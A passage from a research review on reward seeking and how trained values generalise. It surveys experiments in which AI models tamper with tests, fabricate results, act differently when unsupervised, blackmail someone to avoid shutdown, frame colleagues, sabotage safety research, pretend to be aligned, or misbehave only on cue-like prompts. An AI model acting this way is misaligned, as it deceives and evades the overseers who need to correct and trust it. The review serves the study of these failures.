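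A gap in the grader's favour means little if the method produces one for every model. To check this, Højmark and colleagues took gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, and trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 percentage points on comprehensions.

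The results for the user-pleasing model were less reassuring. Before it saw any of the documents, it chose the users' option in 72 percent of 54 conflicts between authorities. Yet on three of the four coding tasks, its average gap between users and the grader slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that training had shifted the gap towards users on all four tasks. They attribute the result to this particular model, which had learned its role less thoroughly than the other two. That may be right, but the method can still show a model favouring the grader when its other behaviour suggests that it prefers users, so changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its sign.

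Training on the documents also changes the behavior the researchers want to measure. The three models chose their trained authority's option in about 70 percent of conflicts before this training and in 37 to 46 percent afterward. They still chose it about three times as often as either alternative.

A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on coding tasks where passing the tests earned reward however the model managed it. Both learned to cheat by tampering with the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured their grader gaps on comprehensions, averaged over the three other authorities:

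| Model | Before training to reward hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mention tampering with tests. A model that had learned only to tamper with tests would not be expected to change how it builds lists, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader about satisfying graders. The difference between the two models fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more.

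Kimi's gap may also be smaller because Højmark and colleagues used the same documents for both models, and these describe OpenAI's grader and leadership. A model from a different company may not connect "OpenAI's grader" with whatever scored its own answers. The rise from 2 to 15 points is still informative, since the documents were the same before and after the training.

### Other explanations for the gap

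A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the team's forum post about the work, objects that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and would expect such training to make the models favor OpenAI's preferences over the grader's. The commenter also finds the leadership's supposed preferences odd, because a strict company policy on quotation marks or for-loops is hard to take seriously, whereas a program that grades code might well check its style.

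The missing safety training matters a lot for predicting how a finished product behaves, but leaving it out makes the effect of reinforcement learning by itself easier to see. Safety training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency, as the commenter acknowledges. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b safety training before releasing it, and the model still had a gap of 33 points. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training could teach a reward-seeking model what safety graders reward without changing its goals. Measuring the gap in the same model before and after safety training would be a good test of this.

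The oddness of the preferences could easily inflate the gap at any one checkpoint. But it could explain the gap's rise during training only if the leadership documents became less believable relative to the grader documents. Højmark and colleagues asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no sign that they fell more for documents about the grader's rivals. The researchers call this weak evidence, because how a model rates a document in front of it may not match how deeply it absorbs that document in training. The honesty test avoids part of the problem, because a company's leadership could quite believably want an honest model.

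A more serious worry is that the models may not have noticed the conflict. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned a planted preference in their reasoning, it was almost always the grader's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that graders reward single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that the leadership wanted double ones. A model that recalls only the grader's preference is not knowingly overruling its developers. The checkpoints could name both preferences when the researchers asked directly, so they had learned the leadership's preference but did not recall it while coding.

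Later checkpoints also mentioned the planted preferences more often, which could have produced some of the rise. Højmark and colleagues tried to rule this out by counting only answers whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and confused none. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7 percent for each pair that included the grader. But this filter removed nearly all the early checkpoint's answers on the ten safety-related tasks and kept answers that recalled only the grader's preference.

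*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post, suggests that researchers write the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, including a sentence that recalls both preferences, and let the model continue from there. If the gap persisted, forgetfulness could not explain it. The honesty test already provides some evidence that the model chose knowingly. In one hand-picked transcript, it recalled that the leadership objected to broken promises and broke its promise anyway.

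Højmark and colleagues also tried the easier method of stating both preferences in the prompt. The early and late checkpoints both moved towards the grader's preferred style in nearly every condition, but the gap did not grow during training, and in many comparisons it shrank. They think the late checkpoint more often recognised the conflict as a test. In rare cases a model explicitly identified it as one and then deliberately chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which would shrink its gap whatever its goals were.

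These are plausible reasons to trust the documents over the prompts. But one of Højmark and colleagues' reasons is that the documents show the rise they expected, which can't count as independent support for that rise. They also had to revise the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. However, they chose the main training settings on gpt-oss models, not on o3, which makes it less likely that they tuned the method to produce this result.

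The method may stop working if models learn to distrust planted beliefs. The team searched about 80,000 answers and found only one in which a model considered that the planted information might be false. The search could detect only doubts that a model had written down.

Even a large and reliable gap would not establish the model's motive. A model might want its grader's approval as an end in itself, or as a way to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Two models with the same gap could therefore behave very differently when no grader is evaluating them.

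### Models that barely learn to cheat

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to make models pursue the grader and found it surprisingly difficult. It should have been easy if pursuing the grader were the natural result of reinforcement learning. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with deliberately flawed graders, covering 26 types of flaw. Hints in the problem descriptions made it possible in principle to work out each flaw.

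They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights on these problems and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. Unless the prompt explicitly asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to reward hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstates the hacking, because some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts that were wrong but passed a weak test.

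EleutherAI then tried a more direct approach, fine-tuning models on 371 examples that exploited 13 types of flaw and testing them on the other 13.

| Model | Exploited new flaws when asked to | Exploited new flaws when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models were equally good at finding flaws and had trained on the same examples, but only GPT-OSS learned to exploit flaws in general. Something about the model, presumably its earlier training, strongly affected whether the behavior generalized. This counts against the fifth statement in the claim about proxies, that the same thing happens across architectures, tasks and training methods.

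EleutherAI's results show that reward hacking does not always develop quickly, even when the grader is flawed and the model is capable of exploiting it. They do not establish that Qwen models are immune, because EleutherAI had the resources for only fairly small models and limited runs. A tendency that grows slowly might become strong in a much longer run.

EleutherAI responded by switching to GPT-OSS because it needed a model that would reward hack to study the behavior. That is sensible, but it means published experiments will tend to use the models that misbehave most readily. The largest grader gap that Højmark and colleagues report for a reward hacker also comes from the GPT-OSS family. A reader who averages over such studies will overestimate how easily a typical model learns to pursue its grader.

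### How much released models differ

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared a wider range of models on the same tasks, such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. The tasks take several steps and offer shortcuts, including skipping a required check, copying answers from files left nearby and altering how the result is measured. Thaman recorded task success and shortcut use separately. Across 13 models, the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table shows five of the models.

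| Model | Tasks completed | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison because they share an architecture and the same pre-training. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pre-trained model. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exploit rate was 0.1 to 2.6 percent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 percent for R1-Zero, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks.

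Reinforcement learning could explain the difference between R1-Zero and V3, but so could the example-based training that only V3 received, which may have taught it how a conscientious assistant behaves. The comparison can't separate these two effects, so Thaman calls it observational. The o3 checkpoints raise a similar problem, since they had a lot of reinforcement learning and no safety training. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers could take a model like V3, add reinforcement learning in stages, and measure its exploit rate after each stage.

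Other companies' models partly fit the same pattern. The exploit rate among OpenAI's models rises from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning. But Anthropic also used reinforcement learning, as one part of a broader process, to train the two Claude models that never took a shortcut on the standard tasks. Opus 4.5 completed about as many tasks as o3, so a low exploit rate doesn't require a less capable model.

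All 13 models exploited flaws at least as often on harder versions of the tasks, and every rate in the table rose. The harder versions had the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, with successful honest runs needing a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. A model with a rate of zero may therefore not have faced a hard enough task, though the increases for the two Claude models were not statistically significant on their own. When Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. These measures removed opportunities to cheat but probably did not make the models less inclined to cheat.

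The benchmark also doesn't show that a model was following the grader rather than the user. The prompt told models to complete the task and did not mention cheating. In 72 percent of exploits where the model's reasoning was visible, the model explicitly justified what it did, often by saying the shortcut was more efficient. A model that finds the answer in a nearby file and copies it may think it is being helpful. The benchmark counts this as an exploit, along with inventing results to satisfy a checker, which is much harder to excuse.

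### Is the failure structural?

From a set of small games, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) draws the broader conclusion that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". If that were right, models would differ only in when they start reward hacking, and better training would not remove the problem while the proxy remained.

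They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of games on small grids, so that language models could play them as text. Several of the games have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, a small game similar to CoastRunners, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the hidden score measures progress round the track. An agent can collect reward without advancing by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

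Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on four of the games. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to go back and forth. The 7-billion and 14-billion models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score of about 0. More detailed feedback on individual steps made no difference in the two other games where it was tested. In one of those games, neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a longer record of past moves helped.

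A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game. It earned an observed reward of 24, slightly more than the back-and-forth models, and a hidden score of 48. The observed reward therefore did not clearly favour going back and forth over completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the trained models found a nearby source of reward at once and never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce it. This is a failure of exploration, which demonstrations of a lap might fix.

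Another game, Island Navigation, supports this reading. Its observed reward and hidden score are identical, so there is no proxy to exploit. The smaller models still learned to walk into the water, because this ended the game quickly and lost less reward than wandering about. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal instead. Since models got stuck on poor strategies even when the reward was right, getting stuck in Boat Race is not good evidence about proxies.

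The word "structural" fits a game called Absent Supervisor much better. A short route passes through a square that carries a penalty, but the penalty counts towards the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the short route earns more observed reward than the safe one, so even an agent that had explored everything would take it. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model made progress, reaching an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The larger model's hidden score was much higher, but it was still about 15 points below its observed reward. The game is designed to produce outer misalignment, so the result shows that a model learns the wrong action when its reward favours that action, but not that every proxy favours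 the wrong action.

The evidence about capable models is also limited. The largest model trained had 14 billion weights, and the researchers stopped its runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor for budget reasons before the results had settled. The capable model that completed laps in Boat Race took the short route in Absent Supervisor, but nobody had told it what the supervisor or the penalty square meant.

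That omission limits what the games can show about graders and users, because a model that doesn't know what anyone wants can't choose the grader over the user. Çağatan and Zhao deliberately left the goal out of their prompts, partly so that models would not recognise the games and recall the safe answer. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, so it had failed partly because it didn't know the task. Stating the goal in every prompt while training on the same flawed reward would let the model choose between the grader and the user, and running the experiment on several model families would show whether they all learn to choose the same way.

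## Experiments on whether trained values carry over to new situations

Most of the experiments so far used a flawed or ambiguous training signal. Developers also train models directly on behaviour they want, such as honesty under pressure, and hope it carries over to situations that training never covered. If divergence from the intended goal were a general law, this should fail with every training method. But the behaviour carries over much better with some methods than with others, and a method can look successful on one test and fail on another.

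### Training on the test and training on the reasons

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could do something clearly wrong to pursue its goal or to survive. In one of them, the agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed that person. Tests that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave are called *honeypots*.

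Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this behaviour. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. They then generated new transcripts using instructions that encouraged the assistant to reflect on its values, and removed those instructions before training.

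Their third dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. The assistant has no decision of its own to make. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
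|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing and discussing values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In both kinds of data, the large improvement came when the answers gave good reasons. The advice format alone did not produce it. In the last step of preparing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without this step misbehaviour fell only to 19 percent. Reasons would help if the problem is ambiguity. An assistant that ignores a chance to blackmail someone might be principled or might not have noticed the chance, and an explanation rules out the second possibility.

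Training on honeypots also failed to improve results on a broader automated audit, on which the model trained on advice did best. Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. That rate was then no longer a useful proxy for good behaviour, because in situations far from the training Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the newer methods.

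Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and judged them largely by the honeypots, so the best results probably overstate the improvement slightly, as regressional Goodhart would predict. But selection alone could hardly explain a drop from 22 percent to 1 percent, and the audit provides a separate check.

The researchers also offer an explanation for the blackmail that does not involve a proxy. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, without the tools that agents use. They think that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way it had learned in pre-training that fictional AIs behave. In support of this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the blackmail happened because safety training did not carry over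 to agentic scenarios, not because the model had learned a proxy for the intended goal.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried to change how the model predicts AIs will behave. They trained models on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about the honeypots. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and larger collections of documents worked better than smaller ones. More varied training also helped, as it had in CoinRun. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training slightly improved behaviour in the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

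The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because the researchers chose environments that target harmlessness. Long training on coding problems with flawed graders would be a much harder test.

### One set of examples, two sets of values

A *Model Spec* is a developer's written description of how its models should behave, like Claude's constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pre-trained models and trained them on documents discussing such a spec before showing them any examples of good behaviour. They expected the documents to determine which lesson a model would draw from the examples.

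Their clearest demonstration used conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

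This is the red-door problem again, except that the researchers could choose which goal the model learned without changing any of the examples. Their task was easier because both goals were simple to describe and neither conflicted with anything the model had already learned strongly.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on honeypots in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The examples were short conversations with no tools. The comparison method used no documents, only the same kind of conversations with the assistant's reasoning written out.

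| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on documents alone reduced misbehaviour much less than combining them with written reasoning. With up to 80,000 conversations, written reasoning alone matched the combination on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. So the documents may mainly help the model learn the same thing from far fewer examples, at least for Qwen3-32B.

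The test was also closer to the training than the difference in format suggests. The spec discussed self-preservation at length, including through Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and the honeypots tested whether a model would accept its own replacement. The model did have to act on a principle it had learned from discussion, but that principle was chosen with this kind of failure in mind.

Explaining the rules in the spec also made models less likely to misinterpret them. When Qwen2.5-32B had learned only a list of rules, it reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases. Adding the values behind the rules cut this to 2 percent, while a spec of the same length that added more detailed rules instead cut it to 12 percent.

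### Documents that made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result with a model similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in fictional scenarios, another on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither kind of document. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, but gave them no safety training.

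On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly behaved alike, and the latter did better on one benchmark. On agentic tests, all three copies had indistinguishable average scores. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the examples in them were good or bad.

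Li and colleagues found that the documents needed to be followed by examples of good behaviour, which OpenAI never used, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. OpenAI's result is still evidence against the idea that stories about good AIs are enough by themselves. It also raises a doubt about Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the effect lasts through reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's reinforcement learning taught skills instead of harmlessness.

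Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that most often produces reward hacking, but when it rewards good behaviour, that behaviour can carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

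### Permission to cheat

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can cause this. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to help write code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

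Nobody had rewarded the model for any of that. Further training on human feedback only partly helped. The model then behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when programming.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable helped. This method is called *inoculation prompting*, and Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced it under that name in separate 2025 papers. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, models that had permission to cheat still cheated, but their wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the method when training Claude, in case it fails to catch some cheating.

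A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of character it is from what it does. Someone who breaks into a building as a security test paid for by the owner has done nothing wrong, but someone who does it against the owner's wishes is a burglar and probably untrustworthy in other ways. Pre-training text is full of such associations between one kind of bad behavior and others. A model that cheats after a warning resembles the burglar, so training that strengthens the cheating may also strengthen the other traits of that character.

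Wichers and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which an instruction that already produces the bad behaviour leaves training with less to change. Suppose training rewards a model until it cheats on 90 percent of tasks. If the model starts at 10 percent, training has to raise the rate by 80 points, and some of that change will spill over into other situations. If an instruction permitting cheating raises the starting rate to 85 percent, only 5 points remain. This would also explain why warnings backfire, because a model warned against cheating starts near zero and has to change more.

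On either account, the reward alone does not determine what a model learns. Rewarding the same cheating equally can produce a model that cheats when allowed to or one that sabotages safety research, depending on how the prompt described the cheating. This weakens any argument that infers a network's goal directly from its reward function, and developers who know the reward still can't be sure which disposition it will produce.

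### How well the finding holds up

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both halves of the result with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, on 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests such as whether they would frame a colleague, but those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

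They then tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and afterwards the model spoke favourably of it, even when challenged. The later training on coding problems gave no such permission in the prompt. In the four runs with the documents, models that learned to cheat had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of the four highest scores all coming from the runs with the documents would be 1 in 126.

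So a model can express the right view of cheating and still learn the wrong lesson from doing it. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to tie reward hacking to particular ethical stances that the model did not already associate with it, models that learned to cheat adopted those stances. The cheese experiment fits this pattern. Kutasov and colleagues' stories fit it less well, because they were meant to override the familiar image of the dangerous AI and seem to have done so. But those models did not then go through training that taught them to cheat.

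Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and got less consistent results. All four models learned to cheat under most settings when given hints about the flaws, but the wider misbehaviour varied a lot. In the four runs with the most egregious examples, the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests was between 4 and 6.4 percent, and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed. Some models that learned about the cheats from documents reached higher averages, up to 12.8 percent, mostly because of one test in which one model framed a colleague 65 percent of the time.

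Inoculation had no measurable benefit there. A commenter noticed that a prompt inviting the model to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment, and Golechha and colleagues replied that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. That seems fair, since inoculation can't reduce misalignment much when there is so little of it. Still, anyone who wants to treat the spread from cheating to general misbehaviour as a law has to explain why it was so weak in several of these models.

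### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A remedy may also hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful conversations and code with unrequested security holes. Even when the insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when a prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming 22 percent of the time.

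Training the models on 10,000 good conversations afterwards did not fix this either. They could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained something that resembled code.

Inoculation has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated with an instruction to be malicious behaved well by default, but that telling them "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back. More worryingly, a prompt about writing *secure* code also brought back some of the bad behaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues got misbehaviour from prompts that merely resembled the inoculating instruction or stated its opposite. They saw less misbehaviour, but still some, when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

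These models showed the intended behaviour on some prompts and a bad goal on others, depending on features of the prompt that no developer would have thought important. A model can therefore have a low average rate of bad behaviour on standard tests but a high rate in a common use such as programming.

### A less hopeful view from inside Anthropic

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey described the work of Anthropic's team studying the inner workings of models in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, "Teaching Claude Why" had reported training that carried over very well to new situations.

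Differences in method explain much of the apparent conflict. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on cases like the test, and Lindsey's "often" allows for methods that generalise better. But when Lindsey wrote, Anthropic had already applied the newer methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey may not have been describing only older ones.

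The rest of the difference is probably because they were looking at different behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour in short fictional dilemmas and a general audit. Lindsey was thinking partly of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After investigating some of these incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It also found that biased reasoning, which had contributed to the incidents, had become less common in successive models, and suspected that better training environments were the reason. Training can evidently improve behaviour across a wide range of situations without preventing serious misbehaviour in others.

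Lindsey was judging from experience and gave no rate, and Kutasov and colleagues' figures come from tests they had partly used to choose their methods. Neither source settles how far the effects of good training carry over to new situations. But together with the other experiments, they make the strongest version of the law hard to maintain, because it implies that the choice of training method should not matter, and it mattered a great deal. A weaker version is still tenable, in which intended values carry over unevenly and developers can't yet predict where they will fail to.

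The harder test would be to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour, train it for a long time against graders it can fool, and then look for misbehaviour using prompts that resemble that training. Kutasov and colleagues write that they neither claim nor believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it. They add that developers will also have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

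## Whether trained networks have a stable objective

Saying that a network "optimises" a proxy implies that the network has a learned objective, as the theorems about maximising agents assume, and not just that training raised its proxy score. That objective should stay much the same across situations, and rewording a prompt should change the network's behaviour only if the new wording changes the best way to reach the objective.

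### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often confuse what shapes a network with what the network pursues. The essay is about policy gradient methods, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm uses reward to adjust the weights, strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action. The network itself need never observe the reward.
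2. When a robot first earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is computing things about rubbish and bins, not about reward.
3. Training therefore builds habits and aims that concern rubbish.
4. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a certain button delivers reward. It will judge that option by the aims it already has. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, so it leaves the button alone.

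Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would press a button that gives it reward instead of cleaning the floor.

Although training selects for networks that earn a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red things in the maze with the red doors. Turner also cites evolution as a counterexample to the idea that selecting for something produces agents that want it. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will end up maximising reward, but they assume that it tries every action, which would quickly destroy a real-world robot.

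People who expect AI to diverge from its designers' goals also use the example of evolution. This is consistent with Turner's position, because he argues against only one proxy, the reward itself. Networks may still pursue other things that accompanied reward in training, and Turner even gives a reason to expect this.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For language models, the second step of Turner's argument is the weak point, because a model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Computations about them can therefore be active from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those too. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still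 predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

The o3 checkpoints support the objection, since their choices increasingly depended on what they believed their grader wanted. But those experiments did not make a model choose between its reward and a finished task, so they do not show that it was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. In nearly all observed reward hacking, models find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, rather than interfering with the reward signal. A model that does this might be pursuing a high score, or it might have a strong habit of making tests pass. Both would produce the same behaviour, which is a reason to look inside the network.

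### Two pulls on one mouse

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a simulated mouse to cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

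The researchers ran the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so "it learned to go to the corner" describes only a minority of its behaviour. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The prediction was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing cheese. Straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, as if seeing cheese nearby made the mouse pursue it. The 11-point improvement is modest, but it indicates that the mouse's choice depends partly on the layout.

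Mini and colleagues next looked at the network's *channels*, grids of numbers that correspond roughly to the picture of the maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels had high values wherever the cheese was. The researchers tested what these channels did by replacing their values with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place.

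The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising one number out of 32,768 inside the network. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it was harder to send to places far from the route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese as well.

Another set of edits affected the two pulls separately. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A "top-right vector", made in a similar way, drew the mouse to the corner when added but had no effect when subtracted. Combining the two edits produced both effects. The results fit better with at least two separate influences, whose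 strength depends on the maze, than with a single setting that trades cheese off against the corner. Changing a single setting in either direction should have changed the mouse's behaviour.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The mouse could get by with fairly simple reactions, but Sokoban requires more. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network that plays it well. Its designers trained it with reinforcement learning and gave it no model of the game or planning procedure.

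Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's movements. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

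A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after edits in random directions.

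| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

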